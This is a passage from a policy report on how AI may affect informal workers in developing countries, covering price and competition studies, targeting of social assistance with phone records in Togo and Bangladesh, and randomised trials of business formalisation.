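Until recently, governments that regulated platforms mostly regulated prices. Kenya capped platform commissions at 18 percent in 2022, and in May 2026 President William Ruto told officials to speed up rules on minimum fares, according to The Standard's *Why 60pc of Kenyans would abandon ride-hailing if fares rise*. Indonesia's experience suggests that minimum fares will do little to raise hourly pay if anyone can still sign up to drive. Malaysia's Gig Workers Act of March 2026 instead extends the national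 social security scheme to gig workers without making them employees, as Tan describes.

The ILO's Convention No. 193 goes further by covering the software as well as the money. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) examines it article by article. De Stefano is a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, so he tends to read unclear wording in workers' favour.

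Under the convention, platforms must tell workers before they start whether automated systems monitor or evaluate them, and how far those systems affect their access to work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms them, and for a review if the platform withholds pay or suspends an account. These reviews require "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano takes this to mean a person with the power to reverse the decision, but a platform could argue that it requires less. A companion recommendation would have given governments more detailed guidance, but negotiators ran out of time to finish it, according to Human Rights Watch. These rules would have been useful to the Kenyan drivers who lost their accounts without a clear way to appeal.

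The convention is weaker on pay. Employees must get at least the minimum wage, but governments need only consider extending it to the self-employed. Platform workers' social security must be no worse than that of other workers with the same employment status, so a self-employed driver has no right to a pension where self-employed market traders have none.

Two other provisions could narrow that gap. Governments have to classify workers mainly by the facts of the job, so a driver who cannot set his own fares or build up his own customers may count as an employee, whatever his contract says. Governments must also help platform workers become formal, including by registering the self-employed, according to ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work*. If platforms had to share their records, registering these workers would be much easier than registering market traders.

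The conference adopted the convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Indonesia's government voted in favour. Bot Populi reports that India's abstained, but it also lists Australia as abstaining, whereas Human Rights Watch counts Australia among the supporters. BWI's *Mauritius* reports that trade unions there were campaigning in September 2026 for their government to ratify the convention. Until a country ratifies it, drivers there have only national law and the platform's terms of service.

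## Studies of prices and competition from larger firms

Market traders set their own prices, unlike drivers on ride-hailing platforms, but they lose customers when the same goods are cheaper elsewhere. AI could lower prices elsewhere by cutting costs in factories, warehouses and supermarkets. Traders would then pay less for what they buy and earn less from what they sell. Economists have measured both effects in earlier cases, such as the arrival of foreign supermarkets in Mexico. There is much less evidence on AI itself.

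### How one price cut helps and hurts the same household

Take an illustrative household that spends everything it earns. About 30 percent of its spending goes on factory goods such as clothes, soap and cooking oil, and 60 percent of its income comes from a stall that sells clothes. Suppose AI makes factory goods 5 percent cheaper, and competition cuts the stall's earnings by 4 percent. The change in the household's living standard is roughly

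(share of spending × fall in price) − (share of income × fall in earnings)

which is (0.30 × 5%) − (0.60 × 4%), or 1.5% − 2.4%. The household ends up 0.9 percent worse off. A neighbour who buys the same things but works as a builder would be 1.5 percent better off.

Fairly small changes to any one of these numbers would turn the loss into a gain.

| | In the example | Household breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
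| Fall in the price of factory goods | 5% | 8% |
| Share of spending on those goods | 30% | 48% |
| Share of income from the stall | 60% | 37.5% |
| Fall in the stall's earnings | 4% | 2.5% |

A stall's earnings can fall by a larger percentage than its prices. If the stall takes 100 shillings a day and pays 50 for stock, a 2 percent price cut with unchanged sales reduces its profit from 50 shillings to 48, which is the 4 percent fall in the example. If the stock also gets 2 percent cheaper, the profit is 49 shillings, a 2 percent fall. The household then loses 1.2 percent from trade but saves 1.5 percent on its shopping, so it gains 0.3 percent overall. The effect on the household therefore depends a good deal on whether the stall's wholesaler also gets cheaper goods, or only the supermarket chains that buy straight from factories.

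### Foreign supermarkets in Mexico

The number of foreign-owned supermarkets in Mexico grew from 365 to 1,335 between January 2002 and March 2014. *Retail Globalization and Household Welfare* (Atkin, Faber and Gonzalez-Navarro, 2015) compared towns before and after their first foreign supermarket opened with towns where none opened in the same period. The chains were expanding across urban Mexico as fast as they could get permits and build stores, so the timing of an opening probably had little to do with local prices. Prices in the two groups had also followed similar trends before the openings.

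Over the two years after a foreign supermarket opened, prices in existing local shops fell by 3 to 4 percent relative to other towns. The foreign supermarkets charged 17 percent less for an identical product than traditional shops, a group that includes corner shops, street markets and street vendors. The average household gained the equivalent of 6.2 percent of its income, nearly all of it through a lower cost of living.

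The people who ran and staffed traditional shops paid for part of this.

| Traditional shops after a foreign supermarket opened | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of shops | −3.9% |
| Average profits | −4.4% to −5.1% |
| Workers' monthly income | −5.9% |
| Number of workers | −11% |

The fall in profits is the least certain of these, because its statistical significance depends on how the researchers weighted the towns.

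Informal workers outside retail did better. The prices of haircuts, taxi rides and domestic cleaning did not change, so a hairdresser could shop more cheaply without having to charge less.

It is harder to say whether a shop worker's household gained. If 60 percent of its income came from a traditional shop and that pay fell by 5.9 percent, the household lost about 3.5 percent of its income. The average saving on the cost of living was 6.4 percent, which would leave it well ahead. But that figure includes a model-based estimate of the value of wider choice and of comforts such as parking and cleaner aisles. When Atkin and colleagues counted only lower prices, the average gain was 3.0 percent, which would leave the shop worker's household slightly worse off. If the worker lost the job altogether, no plausible saving on groceries would make up for it.

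The poorest households also gained less than average. They moved less than 15 percent of their retail spending to the foreign stores, while the richest moved more than half and gained about 50 percent more overall. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a US think tank, the researchers note that Walmart's Mexican business, the largest of the chains, aimed at relatively affluent customers.

Small shops face tougher competition from a chain store in the same neighbourhood. *Surviving Competition* (2023) finds that in Mexico, going from no convenience chain stores like 7-Eleven to the average number reduces the number of small neighbourhood shops by 15 percent. The IDB, a development bank for Latin America and the Caribbean, reports that customers who keep using the small shops buy 10 percent less there. Purchases of packaged goods such as sodas and milk fall by 15 percent, but purchases of fruit,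 vegetables and pastries do not fall.

AI in factories and warehouses would probably help retail chains most with packaged goods. A shopkeeper who buys tomatoes at the central market every morning would have a better chance of keeping her customers than one who mostly sells bottled drinks, at least until machines handle fresh food as cheaply as packaged goods.

### Who buys from informal sellers

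The savings from cheaper factory goods depend on where people shop. *Informality, Consumption Taxes and Redistribution* (Bachas, Gadenne and Jensen, 2023) uses surveys of about 400,000 households in 32 developing countries to estimate how much of each household's spending is informal. Few people know whether a seller pays tax, so the researchers went by the type of shop. They counted street stalls, corner shops, individual service providers and home-grown food as informal, and supermarkets and specialised shops as formal. The rule is crude but fits Mexico well, where only 9.5 percent of traditional shops report paying value-added tax.

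The informal share of spending falls as households get richer in all 32 countries. The last two columns of the table are rough calculations from the study's figures. The third column shows how much a household would save if everything in formal shops became 5 percent cheaper. The fourth shows how much of an extra 100 pesos or francs of spending would be informal, using the finding that, on average, a household with 10 percent more to spend has an informal share about 1 percentage point lower.

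| | Informal share of spending | Saving if formal goods get 5% cheaper | Informal part of an extra 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, poorest tenth | 90% | 0.5% | 80 |
| Rwanda, richest tenth | 70% | 1.5% | 60 |
| Mexico, poorest tenth | 55% | 2.3% | 45 |
| Mexico, richest tenth | 25% | 3.8% | 15 |

Poor households in poor countries would therefore save least from cheaper formal goods, and rich households in middle-income countries most. Judging by the last column, informal traders in a country like Mexico would see little of the extra spending if AI mainly enriches people who already have money. The dual labour market model cannot capture this because it has only one household and one price for informal goods.

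These savings are probably underestimates, because many stalls sell factory goods and may pass on part of a wholesaler's price cut. But traders do not necessarily match supermarkets' price changes. In January 2014 Mexico raised value-added tax from 11 to 16 percent in areas near its borders, and Bachas and colleagues compared prices there with prices in the rest of the country. Modern shops passed on 75 percent of the increase, while traditional shops passed on only 16 percent, an amount small enough to be due to chance. The test used items that people rarely buy in another town, so it is weak evidence about the prices of soap or soft drinks.

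Poor families may also have good reasons to keep buying from stalls. Food prices in the study are 6.7 percent higher in formal shops than in informal ones, the opposite of what the Mexican supermarket study found. Both findings can be true because Atkin and colleagues compared identical packaged products, while formal shops in the wider study may sell better food. Discounts on large packages also don't help families that buy food in small amounts, such as rice by the cup.

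### Phones and fish markets in Kerala

Sellers can gain even when prices fall if they waste less of what they produce. Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, studied sardine fishermen in Kerala, India. Mobile phone service reached one stretch of the coast after another between 1997 and 2001, so he could compare places that had just got service with places that did not yet have it.

Before they had phones, fishermen at sea could not find out prices, and nearly all sold at their home beach. One morning in January 1997, eleven boats at Badagara's beach market found no buyers and dumped their catch. At two neighbouring markets within 15 kilometres, 27 buyers were about to leave without fish, and the price was nearly 10 rupees a kilo.

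Once phones worked offshore, fishermen called ahead and landed their catch where buyers were short of fish. Waste fell from an average of 5 to 8 percent of the catch to zero. Most of the price differences between markets disappeared, except those due to the cost of fuel to reach them.

| Average effect of phones per boat | Change |
|---|---|
| Fish sold per day | +23 kg |
| Price per kilo, for fish that found a buyer | −0.44 rupees (about 5%) |
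| Daily revenue | +205 rupees |
| Daily costs, including the phone | +72 rupees |
| Daily profit | +133 rupees (8 to 9%) |

Consumer prices also fell by about 4 percent, so both buyers and sellers gained. Earnings rose by 97 rupees a day for boats without phones, since other boats no longer crowded into the same market on a good day. They rose by 184 rupees a day for boats with phones, partly because those boats were bigger.

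The sardine study is the best case for AI tools that help informal sellers find customers, but it may be unusual. Sardines spoil within a day, so not knowing where the buyers were was very costly, whereas a clothes trader who fails to sell a shirt can try again the next day. Critics have disputed the study's methods, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Whatever happened to the price of fish?* asks how representative the findings are. An AI service that matched farmers with traders might help as much with ripe tomatoes, but would probably help far less with goods that keep.

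Phones also increased competition among Kerala's boat builders, Jensen and the economist Nolan Miller found in a later study. Most fishermen had bought from a builder near home because they knew little about the others. As they began landing their catch elsewhere, they learned which builders' boats lasted longer. The best builders gained market share and grew, while the worst went out of business. Customers got better boats for their money, and workers in the larger yards specialised more.

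Many small workshops elsewhere may get some of their business from customers who do not know the alternatives. An AI assistant that compared every tailor in Accra by price and past work would send more orders to the good ones, who could then hire. Tailors who now rely on passers-by would lose customers, and not all of them would find jobs with the tailors who are hiring.

### Online shopping in Chinese villages

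E-commerce companies often present rural internet shopping as a way for farmers and craftspeople to reach city customers. The economist Victor Couture and co-authors tested this claim in China with a large online retailer that was opening terminals in villages, where residents could order goods, collect parcels and send out products for sale. They randomly chose which of 100 villages would get a terminal.

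"Connecting the Countryside via E-Commerce" found little sign that expanding e-commerce in rural China raised the earnings of rural producers or workers. The benefits came from cheaper shopping and went to a minority of households, who tended to be younger, richer and further from ordinary shops. Better delivery accounted for most of the gain, and extra help in adapting online shopping to rural customers added little.

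The terminals mostly brought goods into the villages and did little to help villagers sell their own goods elsewhere. An AI shopping agent that placed orders by voice would make buying easier for people who cannot read, but it would not deliver the goods. AI could do more to help villagers sell, for instance by photographing products, writing listings and answering customers, though a village weaver would still need a product that city customers preferred to factory cloth.

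### AI's indirect effects so far

The World Bank expects AI to make some services better and more widely available in developing countries, mainly where the cost of an expert's time has kept people from using them. Its examples are personal tutoring, support for medical decisions and legal help. It thinks this is probably already raising real incomes, which could let families spend more on other things, but says nobody has measured the full extent.

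Its firmer evidence on prices is about electricity, which AI makes more expensive. AI data centres increased their electricity demand by 17 percent in 2025. If that raised power prices by 10 percent, a household that spent 5 percent of its budget on electricity would lose 0.5 percent of its budget, a third of what the illustrative household saves on factory goods.

AI also seems to shift income from workers to the owners of businesses and property. In the European Union, each doubling of AI innovation in a region is associated with a fall of 0.6 to 1.6 percent in the share of income that workers receive. The effect is small and was measured in rich countries, but a similar shift elsewhere would tend to reduce informal traders' sales, because owners tend to be richer than workers, and richer households spend a smaller share of any extra income at informal stalls.

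Lower trade costs are the most promising of these effects. The World Trade Organization estimates that AI could increase world trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040, partly by speeding up customs and overcoming language barriers. The World Bank thinks developing countries could export more as a result, and that export-related jobs are more likely to grow in countries such as Ghana, Egypt and Indonesia, where many people have moved from farming into shops and other basic services. But lower trade costs also make imports cheaper. A tailor's customers in Accra might have more money, but they might also be able to buy a made-to-measure dress from a factory in Asia.

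### Translators, designers and other small sellers

The most direct evidence that AI lowers what small sellers can charge comes from online freelancers, and there is very little of it. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, most of them students, in mid-2025. One designer said that freelancers used to have an unwritten rule against making a logo for less than $5, but that people had started charging one, two or three dollars. The designer blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then design templates and AI.

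A marketing freelancer said clients offered her less and told her they could do the work with AI. This threat could lower her price even if they were wrong or never tried it. Another freelancer said small jobs such as images and content ideas were now usually free.

These accounts show how AI can push prices down, but not how often it does. Only three of the 30 described pressure on prices, and none said their own use of AI had lowered what they charged.

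Working faster can make up for lower prices if workers find enough extra tasks. An experiment that Hasan cites found that ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40 percent. A writer who saved that much time could charge 40 percent less per task and still earn the same per hour, but she would need two-thirds more tasks to fill her day. A designer whose price for a logo fell from $5 to $2 would have to sell two and a half times as many to earn the same amount. But demand seems to be falling. Freelance postings for image creation fell by 17 percent after AI image generators arrived.

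Sometimes workers lose work while prices barely change. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes research on freelance translators, whose earnings fell with no significant change in prices. Web developers on freelance platforms completed more jobs after ChatGPT's release and earned more on average. Hui and colleagues, by contrast, found small falls in both work and pay per job.

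There is almost no direct evidence on the typists, studio photographers and private tutors who serve customers in their own neighbourhoods. Online platforms hold no record of their work, and most take cash. The monthly price surveys that governments use to measure inflation could provide some evidence. Mexico's survey already tracks education fees and haircuts at the same sellers over time, and could show whether tutoring gets cheaper as pupils take up chatbots. It would not detect a loss of pupils if fees stayed the same, so someone would also have to ask tutors how many pupils they teach.

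## Finding workers who are missing from official records

If a private tutor lost half her pupils to a chatbot, no payroll or tax file would record the loss, and most surveys would still count her as employed. To help her, a government would have to notice the loss and then work out whom to pay, and few developing countries can do either quickly. When the pandemic struck, informal workers were missing from every administrative database, according to *Scaling Up Social Assistance Where Data is Scarce*, a World Bank staff paper (Okamura, Ohlenburg and Tesliuc, 2024). Some African governments used phone records and satellite images to find people in need.

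### What each source records

| Source | Who is in it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll and social insurance files | Declared employees of registered firms, usually every month | Off-the-books staff and most own-account workers |
| Tax files | Registered businesses and the sales they declare | Unregistered businesses and undeclared sales |
| Labour force surveys | A sample of households, including informal workers | Changes between rounds and, often, what the self-employed earn |
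| Enterprise surveys with a size threshold | Firms with, say, five or more workers, often only registered ones | Market stalls, family farms and one-person businesses |
| Business censuses | Workplaces that an interviewer can see and visit | Many street vendors and people who work at home, and any change in the years between censuses |
| Platform and payment records | Each trip, sale or transfer as it happens | Cash, work outside the app and people who never joined |

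Labour force surveys are the best starting point because interviewers go to people's homes, so they find a tutor even if her work is on no official list. Brazil and South Africa run theirs every quarter, and India has published monthly figures since 2025, but many low-income countries go several years between surveys. The samples can also be out of date, because statisticians usually draw them from the last census. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) report in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* that only half of the poorest countries had completed a census in the past ten years. Vendors and day labourers in a settlement that has grown up on the edge of a city since the last census may have no chance of being surveyed.

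Enterprise surveys can include even the smallest businesses. India's yearly survey of unincorporated enterprises, unlike the World Bank's survey of AI use, has no minimum size. Its 2023–24 round estimated that there were about 73 million such businesses outside farming and construction, with about 121 million workers.

### Why lost income rarely shows up as unemployment

Under international rules, anyone who worked for pay or profit for at least one hour in the survey week counts as employed. To count as unemployed, a person must have done no work that week, be looking for work and be available to start. Few informal workers can go without income, so people who lose their usual work sell something or take odd jobs and are still counted as employed.

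Nigeria's statistics office used to count people who worked fewer than 20 hours a week as unemployed. It then began counting anyone who worked at least one hour a week as employed, and the official unemployment rate fell from 33.3 percent in late 2020 to 5.3 percent in late 2022, mostly because of this change.

Suppose former clerks take up sewing in Accra and a tailor there has to cut her prices. The figures below are illustrative.

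| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Official status | Employed | Employed |
| Hours of sewing a week | 50 | 55 |
| Earnings per hour, after inflation | 10 cedis | 7 cedis |
| Weekly earnings from sewing | 500 cedis | 385 cedis |
| Second job | None | Sells phone credit in the evening |

A tailor who has lost 23 percent of her sewing income, taken a second job and increased her hours would be missed by statisticians' measure of underemployment, which covers people who work short hours and want more. The measure would pick up a day labourer whose work has fallen from five days a week to three. The tailor's loss would show up only in her hourly earnings and her second job. A question about second jobs is cheap to add to a survey. Earnings are harder to measure because many traders keep no accounts and pay for stock and groceries from the same money.

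Earnings also vary so much between traders that a small survey can miss a large fall. Suppose a survey interviews 400 own-account workers in a city one year and a different 400 the next, and that the standard deviation of their earnings, in logarithms, is 0.9. The margin of error on the change is

1.96 × 0.9 × √(2 ÷ 400) = 0.125

or roughly 12 percent, so a 10 percent fall could pass unnoticed. Going back to the same 400 people works better, because one person's earnings usually change less over a year than earnings differ between people. If the standard deviation of those changes were 0.6, the margin would be 1.96 × 0.6 ÷ √400 = 0.059, or about 6 percent.

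### Automatic triggers

The World Bank suggests that governments agree on warning signs in advance and release support automatically when they appear. The signs it proposes for AI are a sharp rise in unemployment claims in particular occupations, an unusually large fall in a sector's employment, or real-time evidence that exposed industries are automating. A programme in the Sahel already uses early-warning indicators to trigger rapid cash transfers after climate shocks.

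Drought is an easier case because satellites can measure a farm's vegetation even if the farmer is not on any list. But the proposed signs of AI automation come mostly from the formal economy.

Unemployment claims would respond least to job losses among informal workers, because only insured workers can claim. In low-income countries, three out of four people would receive no benefits if they lost their jobs. A hiring freeze would produce no claims. In a middle-income country with unemployment insurance, a jump in clerks' claims could still be an early sign that more people were about to turn to informal work.

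Sector employment figures from payrolls would leave out informal workers. Household surveys would include them, but could show employment in trade and tailoring rising as former clerks moved in, even while the extra competition pushed earnings down. A trigger based on falling employment would then not go off.

Data on AI adoption might give the earliest warning of change in large formal firms, but adoption doesn't necessarily harm workers, since a firm can adopt AI and hire more people. The data would also miss much of the AI that affects informal workers, because their customers are the ones using it.

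The World Bank also writes that real-time analysis of vacancies, platform records and administrative data can reveal displacement months before household surveys do. This is plausible for formal jobs, given the fall in South Asian job advertisements after ChatGPT's release. But the source it cites, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* by Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), studies how to find poor households in Bangladesh. Its data come from a single point in time, and it did not test ways to detect job losses.

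A trigger that responded to the tailor's loss would have to be based on earnings. For example, a government could release support in any district where own-account workers' median hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation, stayed more than 10 percent below the previous year's level for two quarters. Ride-hailing companies could supply similar figures for drivers every week if the law required it.

An earnings trigger would also start payments after a drought or a rise in fuel prices. This would cost the government more, but it is a minor flaw, because a trader who cannot pay her rent needs help whatever the cause. A trigger limited to losses caused by AI would require officials to decide within weeks what caused a loss, and economists who have analysed hundreds of millions of job advertisements still disagree about that.

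### How Togo found people to pay

Togo launched its Novissi programme in April 2020, a month after its first Covid cases. It had no register of poor households and no time to build one, so it used its voter register, which had been updated in late 2019, covered about 87 percent of adults and recorded their occupations. People in and around the capital, Lomé, whose entry listed an informal occupation could sign up by dialling a code on a basic phone and entering their details. About 510,000 people received mobile money payments of roughly $20 a month.

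The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, and Aiken and colleagues helped choose them in two steps. First, they took wealth estimates that a machine-learning model had made from satellite images for each 2.4-by-2.4-kilometre square, and averaged them by canton, Togo's smallest administrative unit. The programme began in the 100 poorest of the 397 cantons.

The second step was to identify poor people in those cantons. A phone survey asked 8,915 people about their households and possessions, and a formula turned each person's answers into a poverty score. The researchers matched these scores to the same people's phone records and trained a model to recognise how poorer people use their phones. The model could then score subscribers who had not been surveyed. Those with low enough scores who registered with a voter card from an eligible canton received payments.

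The researchers compared this with other ways of finding the poorest 29 percent, the share the budget could cover. The table shows the percentage of these people each method would have missed.

| Method | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
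| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal occupations, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Detailed questions about household and assets | Not tested | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

The phone method missed more than half of the people it was meant to find, but in the rural programme it still did better than every other method available to the government. It missed 4 to 21 percent fewer people than selecting whole areas did. (The World Bank's report misprints this range as "421 percent".) The rural figures are less certain than the national ones because they come from checking the phone model against the survey's poverty score, which explains only about half of the variation in household consumption.

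Choosing recipients by informal occupation did worse than a lottery at finding the poorest people. But the Lomé phase was for people whom the lockdown had stopped from working, many of whom had not been among the country's poorest. A government responding to AI would also have to choose between helping people who are poor and helping people who have just lost income.

Registration was also an obstacle. About 40 percent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 percent of those who tried succeeded, after an average of four attempts. If these losses were independent of the algorithm's errors, about 14 percent of the poorest people would have tried to register, succeeded and been correctly identified by the algorithm (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47). More than a quarter of registrations also came from phone numbers with no match in the call records, probably because many of the SIM cards were new.

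### Weaker results in Bangladesh

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* tested the method in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh, where a programme gave about $300 each to 22,000 households. Aiken and colleagues measured the consumption of some 5,000 households and checked what share of the poorest 21 percent each method would identify. Phone records identified 32 percent, neighbours' rankings of households at meetings 26 percent, and a survey of assets and household characteristics 52 percent. Random choice would have identified 21 percent.

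The World Bank calls the phone method "not yet a solution" for finding poor people and reports that only 45 percent of households thought it fair. Part of the gap between Bangladesh and Togo comes from the size of the target group, since a smaller group is harder to target accurately. In both places, the method found about one and a half times as many poor people as random choice. But it was weaker in Bangladesh on a measure that does not depend on group size. Given a poor person and a better-off one, it would rank them correctly 70 percent of the time in rural Togo and 61 percent in Bangladesh, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

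Phone records can still be the better choice when money is short, because a survey has to visit every household. For each household screened, the money that reaches poor people is

share of recipients who are poor × (budget − cost of screening)

Suppose a survey costs $4 per household and phone scoring costs 50 cents. The shares of paid households that were poor are 0.52 and 0.32. These equal the shares of poor households found, because the programme paid as many households as it counted as poor.

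| Budget per household screened | Reaches the poor with a survey | Reaches the poor with phone records |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | $1.04 | $1.76 |
| $9.60 | $2.91 | $2.91 |
| $20 | $8.32 | $6.24 |

The Bangladesh programme had about $62 per household screened, so at these costs a survey would have been well worth it. A programme making small emergency payments across a whole country might have only a few dollars per household. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programmes.

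### Poor people and people who have just lost income

Phone records are much better at identifying people who have been poor for a long time than people whose income has just fallen. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions from phone records with survey answers in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation (1 would be a perfect match) was between 0.20 and 0.59 for household assets, but between −0.01 and 0.03 for income. A laid-off clerk may keep the same phone and call the same relatives for months, so phone records may not show the lost income.

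The Togo researchers suggest it might be possible to train a model on changes in phone use after a crisis. But the World Bank's *Mobile phone data for poverty targeting*, a blog post on the four-country study, notes it is still unclear whether phone data can reliably detect changes in people's livelihoods.

The models also go out of date. In Togo, using a model or phone records that were about 18 months old lost nearly all the accuracy the method had gained over choosing whole areas. *Model Decay CDR Wealth Prediction in Haiti* found that a model trained on a survey from two years earlier predicted wealth 15 to 30 percent less well than a current one, partly because households' wealth rankings had changed. Large-scale automation would also change those rankings, making the models less reliable at the time governments most needed them.

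### Registers that workers join

Governments would have to guess less if informal workers registered before a crisis. India opened its e-Shram portal to them in August 2021, and more than 300 million people have registered with their national identity number and occupation. Most joined within the first year, when registration came with a year of free accident insurance. Many have had little reason to return since, so an occupation listed in 2021 may now be wrong.

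The e-Shram list has helped reveal gaps in other schemes. A comparison with the food ration rolls identified about 80 million registered workers without a ration card, and India's Supreme Court told state governments to issue the cards.

Low-income families in Brazil have a stronger reason to keep their details current, because many programmes, including the main cash transfer, Bolsa Família, use a single register called the Cadastro Único. Local officials interview families for the register, and families have to update their entries at least every two years. Okamura and colleagues list Brazil among the countries whose registers helped them deliver emergency support quickly in 2020. But millions of informal workers had earned too much before the pandemic to be on the register, so the government had to let them apply through an app. In most countries, the Accra tailor would also be missing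 from such a register, because she was not poor until her trade declined.

Benefits can also distort a register. In 2022 Brazil paid families a flat minimum whatever their size, and the number of people registered as living alone rose sharply. Officials removed many of them in a review the following year.

Nigeria built a register by phone during the pandemic. It sent messages to 68 million numbers, and 6.9 million people signed up. Staff then visited households to check their answers and collect about 42 pieces of information on each. This was more accurate than paying everyone who replied, but the first large group of recipients from the register, about 636,000, were not paid until November 2023, far too late to help during the lockdowns.

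### The risks of being counted

Any system that runs through phones leaves out people without one. In rural Togo, 71 percent of men but only 33 percent of women owned a phone in 2018 and 2019. In the Bangladesh study, households without phones were no poorer than others, but in a Malawian pilot, recipients with phones were about 20 percent better off than those without. The charity GiveDirectly, which ran the pilot, therefore followed up its phone enrolment with door-to-door visits. Excluding set-up costs, combining the two cost about half as much per person enrolled as surveying everyone in person.

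Sometimes the simplest approach is to pay everyone in an area. About 80 percent of people in the Malawian pilot area were poor, and phone records would have found 83 percent of them, barely more than the 80 percent that random choice would find. Paying everyone there would exclude nobody and require no phone records.

Phone records are sensitive. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) explains that the Novissi data show whom a person calls, when, for how long and from which phone mast. In Bangladesh, phone company staff turned the records into statistics without names, so neither the researchers nor the government saw the raw data. Programmes can also collect less data. The four-country study found that calls and texts alone predicted wealth almost as well as all the phone data together, so a government could leave out mobile money records, which traders have most reason to worry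 about.

Traders' worries about tax are reasonable. When Uganda and Ghana taxed mobile money, many people went back to cash. France has used AI to find undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs and collected tens of millions of euros in extra property tax. Similar software could look for unregistered workshops. A street vendor without a permit may fear eviction more than tax, and a list of vendors' locations would make eviction easier.

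The number of people who stay off registers for these reasons is hard to estimate, because they cannot be contacted through the registers. A government could reassure some of them by banning the tax office and the police from using welfare records, and by letting people join without registering a business. India's e-Shram register accepts only people who do not pay income tax. But a later government could change such rules, and some traders would expect it to.

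Mistakes can do as much harm as misuse. Between 2015 and 2019, an automated system at the Dutch tax office wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people for welfare fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. Courts, journalists and a parliamentary inquiry helped the people affected. If an algorithm wrongly scored a vendor as too well off for help, she would need at least an office where she could ask a person to review the decision. Okamura and colleagues note that many countries do not yet have laws on how welfare programmes may use phone data.

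## Trials of registration, savings accounts and cash transfers

A government that has found a tailor whose earnings have fallen could register her business, help her save, pay her cash or train her for other work. Researchers have tried most of these with informal workers, often in randomised trials. None of the trials was about AI, but a tailor who has lost customers needs much the same help whether the cause is AI or a new supermarket.

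### Getting small businesses to register

Almost every government has made it easier to register a business since the early 2000s, yet most informal firms have stayed informal. In *The Demand for, and Consequences of, Formalization among Informal Firms in Sri Lanka*, de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2013) found that explaining the process and refunding the fees had no effect on registration. About a fifth of owners registered when offered a payment of half a month's to one month's profit, and about half did when offered two months' profit. Registered firms earned more on average over the next 15 to 31 months, but mainly because a handful of them grew fast.

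Benin created a free, one-day registration for very small businesses. *Can Enhancing the Benefits of Formalization Induce Informal Firms to Become Formal?* (Benhassine, McKenzie and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of ways to promote it among 3,600 firms. Leaflets did not raise registration. Visits from an adviser who explained the benefits and helped with the forms raised it by 9.6 percentage points. Adding business training, help opening a bank account and mediation with the tax office brought the increase to 16.3 points. Firms that registered kept better accounts and suffered less harassment over tax, but their sales and profits did not rise.

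Each extra registration in Benin cost $1,200 to $2,200. The average firm's profit was $79 a month, so the same money would have given its owner 15 to 28 months of profit. Benhassine, McKenzie and colleagues (2018) report in *Does Inducing Informal Firms to Formalize Make Sense?* that this cost exceeds the extra tax these firms will pay over the next decade.

Enforcement gets more firms to register than persuasion does. In Belo Horizonte, Brazil, de Andrade, Bruhn and McKenzie (2013), in *A Helping Hand or the Long Arm of the Law?*, offered some firms information, free registration and a free accountant for a year, and registration did not rise. A visit from a municipal inspector raised a firm's chance of registering by 21 to 27 percentage points, and the extra tax would probably cover the cost of the inspections. Owners had good reason not to register, since staying registered would cost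 the median firm, with one worker, about 5 percent of its yearly income. A larger firm with two employees would also have to hire an accountant, bringing the cost to about 27 percent.

Owners are much more willing to register when registration doesn't involve tax. *How should the government bring small firms into the formal system?* reports a trial in Malawi in which Campos, Goldstein and McKenzie offered firms free help getting a business certificate that carries no tax obligation, and 75 percent accepted. When they also offered help getting a tax number, only about 4 percent took it. A firm with a tax number owed 2 percent of its sales, an average of $18 a month, and each monthly trip to the tax office cost about $7. The certificate alone did not improve firms' performance, but when the researchers added an information session with a bank and the chance to open a business account, sales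 rose by 20 percent and profits by 15 percent.

Ghana has merged business and tax registration, and trial results there look more like Benin's. Asuming, Dzansi and Telli (2025), in *Formalizing the informal sector in Ghana*, ran a trial with 2,943 informal businesses in and around Accra. Waiving the fee of 120 cedis ($7.70) had no effect on registration. Handling the paperwork for owners, who still paid the fee, raised registration by 7.2 percentage points. The increase came mostly from men and better-educated owners, although women own 77 percent of the businesses in the area. Profits did not change.

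Many owners who refused the offers in Ghana feared tax, although the tax office had not contacted any of those who registered through the trial. Asuming and colleagues suggest separating business registration from tax registration, and also that tax authorities could pursue unregistered businesses more aggressively. The Malawian results support separating the two. Even if tougher tax enforcement increased registration, it would do little to help a tailor who had just lost a quarter of her income.

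Employees have more to gain from formalisation than owners do, because it gives them rights against their employer. *Formalizing employment in Africa's small firms* (Fietz, Lakemann and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of business advice among 448 firms in Côte d'Ivoire that had volunteered. Compliance with the minimum wage rose by 12 percentage points and the use of written contracts by 7. Employers seem to have weighed costs and benefits worker by worker, so a shop assistant whose work could be done by software might be the last to get a contract.

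### Whether formalisation should be the goal

In Recommendation 204, adopted in 2015, the ILO asks governments to help workers and businesses become formal while protecting their rights and livelihoods, and to stop formal jobs turning informal. ILO recommendations are not binding, as Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations notes. The case for this goal is that workers with enforceable contracts can claim unpaid wages or sick pay, regular contributions can build up a pension, and more taxpayers give a government more to spend.

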